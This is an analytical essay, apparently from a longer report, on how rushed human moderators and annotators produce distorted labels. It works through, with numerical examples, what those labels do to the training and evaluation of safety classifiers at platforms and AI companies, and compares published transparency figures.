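The participants caught 82 percent of errors such as swapped digits, but only 31 percent of those that required understanding the rules for counting emissions. More time helps people compare two numbers but doesn't teach them the rules, so longer timers would probably do little for raters whose main problem is not knowing the subject.

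Beck and colleagues also recorded how long participants took, which had almost no correlation with accuracy in the raw data. After adjustment for other differences, slower participants were somewhat more accurate, although they also rejected more correct figures. But participants chose their own pace, and the slower ones may have been careful or confused.

Other research suggests that fast work can be good. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) examines three people who labeled the sentiment of tweets. The typical time between labels fell from about 20 seconds in training to under nine by the sixth batch. They spent about as long on tweets they agreed on as on tweets they didn't, so speed didn't seem to cause disagreement. However, all three also began to give the same label to longer runs of tweets, which could be a sign of fading attention.

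The evidence on time limits is mixed. *Cheap IR Evaluation* (2020) cites earlier research in which time limits improved crowd workers' judgments of whether documents were relevant to a search. *Counting on Consensus* (2026), a review of labeling research, reports that strict limits on viewing time reduce performance.

The task may explain the difference. A worker who has already seen that a document is about the wrong city gains nothing from another minute with it, and a time limit keeps her from losing focus or second-guessing the right answer. But when she has to check an answer containing ten factual claims, the limit determines how many she can check.

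### Paying for accuracy

Companies could try to offset the pressure of a timer by paying for accuracy. Beck and colleagues offered half their participants a bonus of £0.75 if they finished among the most accurate 10 percent. The offer had no clear effect, but it was worth only 7.5 pence to the average participant, on top of £1.95 for the task. A larger or more attainable bonus might have worked better. Participants may also have been doing their best already.

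Liu and colleagues propose paying raters a bonus if they do well enough on hidden test questions, which they call golden questions. The company mixes these questions, which have known answers, into the ordinary work. In their experiments, golden questions revealed raters' behavior better than the usual attention checks, which tell people to give a particular response.

A company would need a lot of these questions. According to the theory, the shortfall in this kind of test shrinks at a rate of 1/√(*n* log *n*) with *n* questions, so going from 100 questions to 400 would reduce the remaining shortfall by only a little more than half. Every golden question also takes time a rater could have spent on real work, so a manager with a tight budget will want to use few of them.

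The questions also need highly certain answers, since otherwise a careful rater could fail for a reasonable opinion. That makes them a poor test of how raters handle doubtful cases. A rater who judges the obvious cases correctly in 20 seconds and guesses at the rest could pass every time.

A simpler remedy is to change how the work is timed and paid. *Counting on Consensus* recommends fair hourly rates based on how long tasks really take, more pay for complicated tasks and no excessive time caps. Under hourly pay, the Telus worker could spend ten minutes on a video without losing half the wage. Some raters would take longer than they needed, and the company would have to pay for the extra time, but it could still investigate unusually slow work without canceling tasks at a fixed time limit.

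Doubtful cases matter a great deal in safety work because people often disagree about whether an answer is harmful. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) examined two sets of ratings used for RLHF. When they removed the raters whose answers were most inconsistent, the majority verdict on harmfulness flipped for 18.6% of prompts. Removing a few votes would flip some verdicts by chance, but the inconsistency also leaned in a particular direction. They didn't examine time pressure, so it is unknown how many of the inconsistent raters were in a hurry.

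## Training a safety classifier on distorted decisions

Unlike AI raters, who label data on purpose, content moderators may produce labels as a by-product of closing cases. These labels record what a moderator decided but not why. If she left a threat up because removing it took too many clicks, a safety classifier trained on her decisions gets that threat as an example of a harmless post.

### From decision to label

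Meta uses every decision its reviewers make to train its technology, according to *How Meta prioritizes content for review*, a page it last updated in November 2024. A quota or an appeal penalty that changes reviewers' decisions therefore also changes the training data.

The route from reviewers' decisions to training labels may have become less direct since then. Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026), in *Accounting for Trust and Safety*, write that automated systems decide nearly every item within their scope, and that people now mostly judge samples to measure how good those decisions are. All three work at Meta, though their paper is theoretical and concerns platforms in general. It is unclear whether these judgments also become training labels.

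*Towards Autopilot Labeling for Short Video Content Governance* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how TikTok keeps labeling largely separate from enforcement. Its annotators label videos to train the enforcement classifiers and measure how common each problem is. One annotator is enough for clickbait. For sexually suggestive videos, two people label each video independently and a third settles any disagreement. Labeling a video takes people 35 to 80 seconds.

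These annotators have less reason than moderators to fear an appeal, although quality checkers still sample their work. TikTok does feed labels corrected on appeal back into the training data. If most appeals come from people whose videos lost reach, this will correct wrong removals in the data but leave missed violations uncorrected.

AI developers have disclosed less about who labels their training data. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), developers of traditional safety classifiers curate thousands of safe and unsafe examples by hand. The classifier isn't given the written policy and has to infer it from the labels. OpenAI trained a newer internal tool, Safety Reasoner, by rewarding it for matching the correct judgments of human experts. The announcement doesn't specify who the experts were, how long they had for each item or whether any of their judgments came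 from enforcement cases. OpenAI also runs one system of monitoring, review and enforcement for its text and voice models, but it is unclear whether decisions from that system become labels.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of August 2026, as quoted by ConductAtlas, commits the company to updating its classifiers with data from monitoring, incident response, bug bounties and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to break the safeguards). That data could include reviewers' decisions, but this is unclear from the quoted wording. Anthropic has also generated labeled examples from written rules, a method described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025).

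A label can also become wrong after a reviewer assigns it. TikTok often changes its labeling guidelines every month, and *Policy-as-Prompt* (2025) notes that relabeling old data after such a change is often impractical. A classifier may therefore learn from decisions that were correct under guidelines that have since changed.

### What 390 wrong labels do

Suppose reviewers judge 10,000 items, of which 1,000 break a rule. They are rushed and lose points when an author wins an appeal, so they tend to leave doubtful items up. They miss 30 percent of the violations and wrongly remove 1 percent of the harmless items.

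| | Labeled a violation | Labeled harmless |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 violations | 700 | 300 |
| 9,000 harmless items | 90 | 8,910 |
| All 10,000 items | 790 | 9,210 |

Only 390 labels, or 3.9 percent, are wrong. If the auditor were always right, these reviewers would have a quality score of 96.1 percent and meet the 95 percent target Facebook set in Phoenix.

A classifier trained on these labels estimates how likely an item is to have a positive label, given its words, pictures and other features. Let *p* be the true share of violations among items whose features look alike to the classifier. Take 100 items with *p* = 0.6. Sixty are violations, and the reviewers remove 70 percent of them, or 42. Forty are harmless, and the reviewers remove 1 percent of them, or 0.4 on average. The group has 42.4 positive labels, so with enough data the classifier learns a score of 0.424 instead of 0.6. For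 any *p*, the score is

0.7*p* + 0.01(1 − *p*) = 0.69*p* + 0.01.

This step assumes that errors depend only on whether an item actually violates the rule. Under this assumption, a blatant threat and a subtle one each have a 30 percent chance of being missed.

If the developer flags every item with a score above 0.5, the classifier flags only those with

*p* > (0.5 − 0.01) / 0.69 ≈ 0.71.

The classifier's effective decision threshold has become *p* = 0.71, although nobody chose that number, so it leaves up the items with *p* = 0.6. It gives even a certain violation a score of only 0.70.

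The developer can fix this without retraining. An item with *p* = 0.5 scores 0.69 × 0.5 + 0.01 = 0.355, so lowering the cutoff from 0.5 to 0.355 restores the intended threshold. This works because the wrong labels compress the scores but the score still rises with *p*, which keeps the items in the right order. A platform that sends the 500 highest-scoring items to reviewers each day would send the same 500 as it would with correct labels, apart from the extra imprecision that noisy labels cause when data is limited.

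To calculate the 0.355, however, the developer has to know the 30 percent and the 1 percent. The stored decisions don't contain those numbers, so somebody has to judge a sample of the items again, more carefully.

### When errors cluster

Now suppose the same reviewers miss violations mainly in long videos, because they can't watch those videos to the end. Two-thirds of the violations are in short videos, where reviewers miss 10 percent, and the other third are in long videos, where reviewers miss 70 percent. Overall, they still miss 30 percent of violations. They also still wrongly remove 1 percent of harmless videos, whether short or long.

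| Videos | Learned score | Flagged at a cutoff of 0.5 | Flagged at a cutoff of 0.355 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same errors everywhere | 0.69*p* + 0.01 | if *p* > 0.71 | if *p* > 0.50 |
| Short | 0.89*p* + 0.01 | if *p* > 0.55 | if *p* > 0.39 |
| Long | 0.29*p* + 0.01 | never | never |

The repaired cutoff makes the classifier too harsh on short videos and doesn't improve its decisions on long ones. A long video that certainly breaks the rule scores 0.30, slightly below a short video with a one-in-three chance of breaking it. Because the scores rank the videos in the wrong order, no single cutoff can fix the problem. Separate cutoffs of 0.455 for short videos and 0.155 for long ones would fix it, but the developer can set them only after learning that length matters and measuring the errors for each group.

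Yue and Vance (2026) give a general version of this result in *"You" Is Not Toxic*. If a labeler's error rates are the same in every group, labeling multiplies any real difference between groups by a factor equal to the share of violations caught minus the share of harmless items flagged. In the example, that factor is 0.70 − 0.01 = 0.69, so a true difference of 10 percentage points is measured as 6.9. Error rates that differ between groups can create a difference where none exists or reverse a real one.

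Yue and Vance found such a reversal in 1.25 million news comments. Among comments that human raters called non-toxic, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku flagged 12 percent of those without the word "you" and 51 percent of those that used it four or more times. A single human rater flagged 6 and 10 percent of the same two groups. People address each other more often deep in a reply thread, so Haiku's labels showed toxicity rising by 0.93 percentage points with each level of replies, although the human labels showed it falling by 0.12 points. A standard correction for the labeler's overall error rates raised Haiku's false trend to 2.02 points, because it also magnified the part caused by "you". The same arithmetic applies to the errors of a hurried reviewer who skips the ends of long videos.

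Errors can also cluster in doubtful cases, as the threshold model from the beginning implies. Suppose a reviewer judges every *p* correctly but, for fear of appeals, removes only items above 0.7. If the classifier has the same evidence, it learns to score everything above 0.7 as 1 and everything below as 0. An item at 0.69 then gets the same score as one at 0.01, and moving the classifier's cutoff doesn't change which items it removes. A consistently timid reviewer can therefore produce worse training data than a careless one with the same quality score. In practice, reviewers' thresholds differ, so the classifier's scores rise more gradually with *p* and preserve some of the ranking.

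Doubtful cases are common. *The Gray Area* (Alipour, Phadke and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 4.3 million moderation actions from 24 Reddit communities and found that about one case in seven was disputed, meaning at least two moderators made conflicting decisions. Language models matched the final decision less often in disputed cases. The communities had volunteered to publish their logs and were mostly political or controversial, so disputes may be rarer elsewhere.

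What a classifier learns also depends on which decision the company stores for each case. In the Reddit logs, almost half of the disputed cases involved an automated moderator. When a case began with a bot and ended with a person, the person had usually restored something the bot had removed. A classifier trained on the first decisions would therefore learn to remove too much, while training on the final decisions would teach it the person's corrections. If each item in a queue gets only one hurried review, there are no later corrections to train on.

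### Items that nobody reviewed

If no reviewer opens a post, no decision about it is recorded. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju et al., 2017) illustrates this problem with bail. A court finds out whether a defendant fails to return only if the judge releases him. If a judge jails everyone who seems evasive in the courtroom, the behavior of the released defendants is a poor guide to how the jailed ones would have behaved, even if their files look identical, because the files don't mention evasiveness.

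Moderation has a similar gap, and *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists it among the affected fields. Meta prioritizes posts for review by how severe the possible harm is, how fast they are spreading and how likely they are to break a rule. OpenAI uses small classifiers to select the content that Safety Reasoner examines. Both arrangements save effort. Meta reports that its reviewers used to spend too much time on posts that were mild or plainly harmless. But a classifier that selects content for review also determines which examples are available to train its successor.

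Suppose 800 of the 1,000 violations use familiar wording and 200 use new slang. The classifier sends 1,000 of the 10,000 items to reviewers, including all 800 familiar violations but only five in slang. Even if the reviewers make no mistakes, those five are the developer's only labeled examples of slang violations. If the developer counts unreviewed items as harmless, the other 195 will be mislabeled in the data. The next classifier will rank slang even lower, and reviewers will see less of it.

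The developer needs labels from outside the queue, because more from inside it won't help. If reviewers also judge 500 items chosen at random from the 9,000 that the classifier passed over, they should find about 11 of the 195 missing violations. Each sampled item represents 18, so finding 11 violations would suggest about 198 among the 9,000, with a wide margin of error. U.S. Bank tested alerts below its cutoff for the same purpose, but only those just below it.

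Random review takes a lot of reviewer time, since 489 of the 500 items turn out to be harmless. Statistical adjustment takes less but relies on strong assumptions. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) obtains exact answers only if the recorded features explain which items went unlabeled, apart from chance, and if every kind of item had some chance of getting a label. A platform can guarantee both conditions by randomly choosing some items to label, unless reviewers skip items for reasons that nobody records.

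*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) explains why standard corrections for unrepresentative samples often fail here. It proposes filling some of the gap in the data with cases on which experts consistently agree. This is sensible when the agreement comes from expertise, but reviewers with a 20-second target may agree just as consistently because they all take the same shortcut.

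### How many labels are wrong

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, estimated that at least 3.3 percent of labels were wrong, on average, in ten common test sets of images, text and audio. They used an algorithm to flag suspicious labels, then asked people to check them, and 51 percent of those labels were wrong. These were general-purpose datasets, and safety rules are usually harder to apply than a label like "cat".

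Newer figures from safety work are much higher. Chen and colleagues report an F1 score of 0.73 for TikTok's human labels of sexually suggestive videos. F1 combines the share of violations that annotators find with the share of their positive labels that are right. If the two shares were equal, annotators would miss about one violation in four, and about one in four of their positive labels would be wrong. The invented reviewers in the example have an F1 score of 0.78, so their error rates are not unusually high. The comparison is rough because F1 also depends on how common violations are.

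Disagreement between labelers sets a lower limit on their error rate. Berlin and Swanda (2026), in *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, had people apply detailed rules to 392 conversations from HarmBench, a set of harmful requests for testing AI models. In 30 percent of cases, three annotators did not all agree on whether the user intended a nonviolent crime. If each conversation has one right answer, at least one of the three was wrong in each of those cases, so at least 10 percent of all their labels on this question were wrong. For hate speech, where the rules are simpler, they disagreed in only 2 percent of cases.

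*Adjudicator* (2025) cites earlier work for a still higher figure, human error rates of up to 40 percent in fields like content moderation. Because that figure is a maximum, it is little help in estimating the error rate of an ordinary queue. None of these figures separates mistakes caused by time pressure from those caused by vague rules or poor training.

Audits that start from suspicious labels can also miss errors that reviewers make consistently. *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024) uses language models to pick out labels that look wrong, which experts then check. In one case, the dataset had marked a sentence about a coronavirus isolation facility as unsupported, although it only rephrased the source text. The models gave it a 99 percent chance of being supported, and the experts agreed. This method works well for isolated mistakes, but if reviewers nearly always pass long videos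 and the checking model has learned from their decisions, another wrongly passed long video won't look suspicious. *Detecting Label Errors by using Pre-Trained Language Models* (2022) notes that many such methods have been evaluated only on errors that researchers inserted, which may be easier to find than the ones people make.

The same paper cites evidence that pretraining, in which a model first learns from large amounts of general text, gives it some resistance to label errors. That is plausible for scattered mistakes, because only a few examples conflict with what the model has already learned about threats. Pretraining offers less protection against a consistent mistake, because the repeated error looks like part of the rule. Northcutt and colleagues found that smaller models may be more useful than larger ones when many labels are wrong.

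TikTok's results show how hard it is to trace a classifier's failures to its labels. One model, trained on human labels, found only 47 percent of sexually suggestive videos, though 92 percent of the videos it flagged were violations. In the example, labels from reviewers who miss violations produce this pattern. However, only about 10 percent of the training videos were violations, compared with about half of the test videos, and that difference could also make a model flag too few videos. The same type of model found 70 percent of clickbait, but a much larger share of its flags were wrong.

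### Repairing the labels

The most useful remedy is to give a random sample of past items the blind, untimed second review suggested earlier for banks. In the example, a sample of 2,000 of the 10,000 items would contain about 200 violations, enough to measure the 30 percent miss rate to within about 6 points. That puts the correct cutoff between 0.325 and 0.385, which is much better than leaving it at 0.5. The second judgments also have to be better than the first. Reviewers may repeat the original decision if they still expect a bad mark for disagreeing with it.

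In *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, Chew and Williams (2026) have ordinary annotators judge a random sample and experts check only part of it. The expert checks correct the annotators' labels, which then correct the automated labels on everything else. In simulations and tests with Wikipedia comments, this reduced the typical error by 10 to 17 percent compared with using the experts' labels alone, as long as the annotators' labels contained useful information. The method corrects statistics, such as the share of posts that break a rule. It doesn't by itself produce a better classifier, but it can supply the error rates needed to adjust one.

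A small set of careful labels can also train some classifiers directly. In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, Wu and Wei (2026) studied probes, which are small classifiers that read a language model's internal activity. When the task was to tell true statements from false ones, a probe on a 0.5-billion-parameter model needed 8,200 labels to get halfway from guessing to its best performance, while a probe on a 72-billion-parameter model needed 240. By the fitted formula, 2,400 labels would take the larger model's probe 91 percent of the way.

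Labeling 2,400 examples carefully, at five minutes each, would take 200 hours, while labeling 10,000 at 19 seconds each takes 53. The careful set takes almost four times as long but may be worth it. Wu and Wei knew their labels from how they built the examples, for instance by replacing the army with the Marine Corps in a true statement about someone's service, and half of the examples were positive. Violations in a real queue are rarer and messier, so a classifier trained on one would probably need more labels.

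Collecting several labels per item removes much of the random error. If three reviewers each miss 30 percent of violations independently and the majority decides, the miss rate falls to 22 percent, and wrong removals fall from 1 percent to 0.03 percent. If each reviewer missed 10 percent, the majority would miss only 3 percent. *Deep Active Re-Labeling* (2026) likewise finds that repeated relabeling reduces errors, assuming the errors are rare and independent. Errors are not independent when reviewers share a time target, since all three may stop watching a long video before the violation appears.

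Storing the handle time and the queue with each label would help a developer find such clusters, and it takes little extra work because the software already records both. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) supports the idea by treating labeling as a measurement that depends on the item, the annotator and the circumstances. Deleting all the fast labels would remove many of the clearest violations, because reviewers decide obvious cases quickly. It would be better to divide the untimed sample by handle time and type of item. If ten-second decisions were wrong 2 percent of the time for short texts and 40 percent of the time for ten-minute videos, only the second group would need new labels.

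Noise-corrected training builds the known error rates into the learning process. In the example, the developer would convert the model's estimate *p* into 0.69*p* + 0.01 before comparing it with each label, so that the model learns *p* itself. This has the same weakness as moving the cutoff, because one pair of error rates can't describe both short and long videos. Other methods try to correct individual labels. *A Data-Centric Framework for Detecting and Correcting Corrupted Labels* (2026) describes one that estimates each item's most likely correct label from its relationships to other items. The method improved corrections across several datasets and types of error, but according to the paper, reliable correction has received less attention than detection. When a whole group of similar items has the wrong label, comparing an item with its neighbors will reinforce the mistake.

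Old decisions are easier to reuse if someone checks them first. *Case as Judge* (2026) describes a system in which new decisions go into a temporary log and moderators check a sample against the current policy. When a rule changes, software finds past cases that resemble a few new examples, so moderators can update those cases without relabeling everything.

### Labels written by AI from a policy

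A language model can label items against a written policy without the pressure of quotas, bonuses or appeals. It can also work through long rules without fatigue. Berlin and Swanda's definition of harassment is more than 300 lines long, which is too much for an annotator to keep in mind, so people rely on intuition. The moderators in India did much the same when they reduced their guidelines to a private list. When three AI models from different companies and three human annotators used the same rules to label conversations for nonviolent crime, the models disagreed on 8 percent of conversations and the people on 30 percent.

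Agreement between models is weaker evidence than agreement between people if the models make the same mistakes. Berlin and Swanda used models from different companies for this reason. Chen and colleagues found that a second or third AI labeler often repeated the first one's label, so TikTok uses one AI labeler and has people settle doubtful cases.

AI labels can also inherit the old distortions. Safety Reasoner learned by matching human experts' judgments, so if those experts were too lenient with some kind of content, the training rewarded it for the same leniency. A written policy can pass on mistakes too. Berlin and Swanda drew the worked examples for their rules partly from a human review team's past rulings. If the team leader in Phoenix had contributed his rule about fingers depressing the skin, an AI labeler would have followed it more closely than any reviewer did. But the mistake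 would be visible in the document, where somebody could fix it once, whereas a habit spread across a million stored decisions is much harder to find.

AI labelers can also miss parts of a video, because computing costs limit how much they process. TikTok's most advanced labeler processes 16 frames of each video, regardless of length. In a three-minute video, that is one frame every 11 seconds, so a three-second scene would fall between frames nearly three times out of four. The labeler also can't process sound. Chen and colleagues say these failures are relatively rare. But they occur in the same long videos that hurried people don't finish, so combining human and AI labels might not cancel the errors.

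Other choices make AI labels harsher. TikTok's guideline on sexually suggestive videos has 17 parts, and a video counts as a violation if the model labels it as breaking any of them. If the model wrongly applied each part to 1 percent of harmless videos, and these errors were independent, it would flag 16 percent of harmless videos overall. In TikTok's tests, splitting the guideline this way raised the share of violations found from 22 to 48 percent, but lowered the share of flagged videos that were violations from 97 to 92 percent. TikTok's best single labeler wrongly flagged 9 percent of harmless videos overall, but 13 percent in the language group where it did worst.

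Good human labels therefore still matter. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports that the two models, which read a policy and apply it, matched the reference labels for every policy at once in only 44 to 52 percent of cases. This is a demanding test, since one wrong label counts as a failure. OpenAI also found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality labels can still do better than a model that reads the policy.

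TikTok accepts AI labels only when the model is confident and sends the rest to people, which reduced human work by 27 to 85 percent depending on the type of content. This could leave reviewers more rushed on the work that remains. Suppose 85 of every 100 videos take a person 20 seconds each and the other 15 take two minutes each, for an average of 35 seconds. Once AI labels the easy 85, the average for people rises to two minutes. If a manager still expects an average of 35 seconds, reviewers will have less than a third of the time they need to label the hardest videos.

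## Testing a safety classifier against distorted decisions

Before a company relies on a safety classifier, it tests the classifier on a reference set, a collection of items it believes are correctly labeled. If those labels come from the same hurried decisions used to train the classifier, the classifier can score well by repeating the reviewers' mistakes.

### How a perfect classifier loses

In the training example, reviewers caught 700 of the 1,000 violations among 10,000 items and wrongly removed 90 harmless items, so their records list 790 items as violations. Testing the classifier against those records measures its precision, which is the share of the items it flags that are recorded as violations, and its recall, which is the share of recorded violations that it flags.

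A perfect classifier flags only the 1,000 real violations. The reviewers removed just 700 of those, so the classifier's precision measured against their decisions is 70 percent. Its recall is 89 percent because it doesn't flag the 90 harmless items that the reviewers also removed. A classifier that copies every reviewer decision, including the mistakes, scores 100 percent on both measures.

Real classifiers fall in between. In the table, the "very good" one finds 950 of the violations and wrongly flags 20 harmless items. The "near copy" flags 680 of the violations that reviewers caught, 10 that they missed and 60 of the harmless items they wrongly removed.

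| Classifier | Precision against the records | Recall against the records | True precision | True recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 70% | 89% | 100% | 100% |
| Very good | 69% | 84% | 98% | 95% |
| Near copy | 99% | 94% | 92% | 69% |
| Exact copy | 100% | 100% | 89% | 70% |

A developer who trusted the records would release the near copy, which misses 310 violations, instead of the very good classifier, which misses 50. The developer would also see improvements as failures. If the exact copy were trained to find 150 of the violations that reviewers had missed, its true recall would rise from 70 to 85 percent, but its measured precision would fall from 100 to 84 percent.

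A classifier can copy reviewers' mistakes only if they follow a pattern, such as passing long videos. If reviewers missed 30 percent of violations at random, no classifier could expect a measured precision above 70 percent, because it couldn't know which violations they had overlooked. A score of 99 percent would therefore suggest that the misses follow a pattern and that the classifier has learned it. The developer can recognize this only after measuring how many violations the reviewers miss.

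A common shortcut is to recheck only the items on which the classifier and the records disagree. For the near copy, these are 60 items out of 10,000. Correcting their labels raises the classifier's measured precision to 100 percent and its measured recall to 97 percent. Its true recall is still 69 percent, because the recheck leaves out the 290 violations that both the reviewers and the classifier missed.

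Appeals and audits may also miss distorted decisions. Agarwal and colleagues point out that if the classifier, appeal reviewers and auditors all misread a policy in the same way, measured precision goes up and the number of successful appeals goes down. Both measures would then indicate that the classifier works well, and they would seem to do so independently.

### Error rates in European reports

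The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to publish indicators of how accurate their automated moderation is. It doesn't define accuracy, so a platform can base the figure on a sample of decisions that people have rechecked or only on complaints.

Meta (2025) used complaints and other corrections to calculate an "automation overturn rate", the share of automated actions that it later reversed. For the first half of 2025, the rate was 4.1 percent for Facebook and Instagram together. Meta cautioned that some reversals don't correct an error and that some errors are never reversed. It also counted reversals only through the end of July, though users have at least six months to complain.

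On Instagram, the error rate ranged from 6.1 percent for Spanish to 22.1 percent for Danish. The software may be much worse at Danish, but Danish speakers may also complain more often or get a more sympathetic second review. A company can lower this kind of error rate by granting fewer appeals, and the rate leaves out missed violations.

In 2019, an expert group commissioned by Facebook recommended that the company publish precision and recall, according to Davy in *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency*. The group also warned against using reversals on appeal as the only public measure of accuracy. A new EU reporting template, in force since July 2025, includes both precision and recall.

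Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, collected the first results, which cover the second half of 2025. The last column of the table below is a calculation from their figures. If a platform's three figures describe the same set of items, the share of violations in that set is

(1 − accuracy) / (1 − recall + recall × (1 − precision) / precision),

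where accuracy is the share of all items that the software judged correctly.

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share of violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% | 1% or less |
| YouTube, users' content | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% | about 1% |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% | under 2% |
| LinkedIn | 99% | 98% | 87% | about 7% |
| YouTube, ads | 97.7% | 96.3% | 99.96% | about 59% |
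| Pinterest | 92% | 96% | 93% | about 74% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% | about 75% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | about 96% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% | none possible |

Accuracy is a poor measure when violations are rare. YouTube's software found three in every 2,000 violations in users' content, yet it was almost 99 percent accurate, about the same as software that never flagged anything would have been.

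The platforms also seem to have tested their software on very different material. The highest recall figures all come from test sets that apparently consisted mostly of violations, which could happen if a platform tested only items that somebody had already flagged. Facebook's test set looks more like ordinary posts, so Facebook's recall of 52 percent may reflect a harder test rather than worse software than TikTok's.

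The template may have caused some of this confusion. Agarwal and colleagues quote it as calling for precision and recall "for automatically removed content". But recall can't be measured on removed content alone, because it also depends on the violations the software failed to remove.

Snapchat reported 94 percent precision, 95 percent recall and 84 percent accuracy, but these figures can't all describe the same items under the usual definitions. The precision figure limits wrong flags to 6 percent of all items, and the recall figure limits missed violations to 5 percent, so accuracy would have to be at least 89 percent. Snapchat may have used different samples or another definition.

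It is also unclear how much the new figures still depend on appeals. Facebook's precision of 96 percent means that 4 percent of its flags were wrong, which is very close to Meta's earlier overturn rate of 4.1 percent, though this may be a coincidence. Meta's precision figures for the third quarter of 2025, which come from judged samples, were several points lower, but they cover all regions and include human as well as automated decisions.

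Users have appealed 165 million decisions since the Act took effect, and platforms have reversed 30 percent of them, according to the European Commission. Maynard, a blogger who analyzed the reports for the second half of 2025, calculates a reversal rate of 39.1 percent among complaints with a known outcome.

YouTube's corrected decisions would be a poor reference set for safety, because a classifier tested on them would mainly have to predict which videos suit advertisers. According to Google's *EU Digital Services Act (EU DSA) Biannual VLOSE/VLOP Transparency Report* (2025), YouTube received 483,750 complaints about action it had taken in the first half of 2025 and only 5,782 about reports it had not acted on. It reversed 56 percent of the decisions it reconsidered, and most of those reversals concerned limits on creators' income.

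### Account bans at AI companies

AI companies ban users for reasons such as fraud or repeated attempts to get dangerous help from a model. *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) gives Anthropic's figures for the first half of 2026. Anthropic reported 1.45 million bans for the second half of 2025, and the campaign site No AI Lockout quotes the company's appeal figures for that period.

| | July–December 2025 | January–June 2026 |
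|---|---|---|
| Accounts banned | 1.45 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 52,000 | 398,000 |
| Bans overturned | 1,700 | 42,000 |
| Overturned, share of appeals | 3.3% | 10.6% |
| Overturned, share of bans | 0.12% | 0.37% |

Bans and appeals both grew nearly eightfold, while overturned bans grew about 25-fold. Anthropic may have made more mistakes, or it may have become better at correcting them. The reasons for the bans may also have changed. According to an Anthropic help page, the company bans accounts for breaking its usage policy and for signing up from an unsupported country, but the totals don't separate the two. If most of the ten million additional bans were for location, we can learn very little from the figures about the classifiers that look for harmful use.

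The totals also don't include an estimate of how many violators kept their accounts. They leave out anyone whose harmless question is refused, unless a ban follows.

OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*, the company's main page about enforcement, doesn't give worldwide totals for bans, appeals or reversals, though it does give other figures, such as the 126,597 child safety reports OpenAI made in the first half of 2026. OpenAI publishes EU complaint data in separate spreadsheets, and its *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* explains how to read them. According to the letter, OpenAI counts a warning to a user as a suspension of service, and it counts two actions if it removes an item and closes the account. The numbers could therefore easily mislead someone. For example, a rise in "suspensions" could mean that OpenAI had started warning people before punishing them.

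Missed violations are harder to find from outside. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports* describes a small test in September 2025, in which researchers posed as a 13-year-old girl in Dublin, talked to ChatGPT about self-harm and eating disorders, and submitted reports through OpenAI's form for EU users. Twenty reports are too few to estimate a rate, and a company can act on a report without answering it. But if a company doesn't follow up on reports like these, the violations won't appear in its enforcement figures.

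### Comparing models with human moderators

Recent comparisons between language models and human moderators differ in how they set the correct answers, and this can determine which scores higher. In Meta's tests, models made fewer mistakes than people and found more violations. Meta can't have used those people's decisions as the correct answers, because the people would then have had a perfect score. Somebody else must have set the correct answers, so the result is only as reliable as that person's judgment.

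In a 2026 study of Reddit moderation, Alipour and colleagues compared models' decisions with the moderators' final decisions, so a model could at best equal the moderators. Agreement was lower in disputed cases. The models may be bad at difficult cases, or the moderators' final decision may have been no better than the one it replaced.

Berlin and Swanda avoided the problem by measuring how often labelers disagreed with each other, but disagreement rates can't establish whether the models or the people were right more often.

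TikTok's study, by Chen and colleagues, scored human annotators as well as models, so it also needed a standard other than the annotators' own labels. About half the videos in its test were violations, which raised the share of flags that were correct. That share was 92 percent for one model, but it would fall to 56 percent if only one video in ten broke the rule and the model made errors at the same rates.

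A comparison between a model and human reviewers should also state how long the reviewers had for each item. A model that beats reviewers who have 20 seconds per item might lose to the same reviewers with two minutes. Beating them at 20 seconds may be enough for a company that will never give them two minutes, but it doesn't make the model's labels a good reference set.

### Old targets in a new form

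The people who set a classifier's cutoff still have targets to meet. If a team can review only 500 items a day, its manager has an incentive to choose a cutoff that produces about 500 flags, as U.S. Bank did with its alerts. If 1,000 items a day break a rule, even a classifier that ranks items perfectly will catch only about half of them at that cutoff. Precision may still be high, because the items with the highest scores are usually the clearest cases.

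Measuring customer satisfaction can have a similar effect when users complain about refusals. Suppose an AI system receives 10,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful, and a classifier blocks 90 harmful requests and 300 harmless ones. If one in ten wrongly refused users complains, the company gets 30 complaints. In response, it raises the cutoff, and the classifier now blocks 60 harmful requests and 120 harmless ones.

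Complaints fall from 30 to 12, while harmful requests that get through rise from 10 to 40. Few of the people who made those requests will complain, since they got what they asked for. The change might still be right if, for example, the harm is mild and the refusals were keeping people from getting medical information, but the company can't judge that from the complaints.

After launching an automated system, Meta monitors how many actions it takes, how many appeals follow and how many of those succeed. Engineers may investigate if the numbers look abnormal. This is a good way to catch a classifier that suddenly removes too much, but it may miss one that gradually stops recognizing a new type of scam, because that classifier produces fewer removals and fewer appeals.

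As another safeguard, Meta runs new software on current content before a full launch, without letting it act, and has people check what it would have done. Meta also audits random samples of decisions by both software and reviewers. How well these audits protect against missed violations depends on how many unflagged items the samples include.

### Designing a sounder test

A better reference set starts with a random sample of everything the classifier sees, including items that no user, reviewer or software has flagged. Several people then judge each item with no time limit and without seeing the original decision, the classifier's score or each other's answers. Ideally, some of them come from outside the team that wrote the policy, since team members would find it hard to notice a misunderstanding they share.

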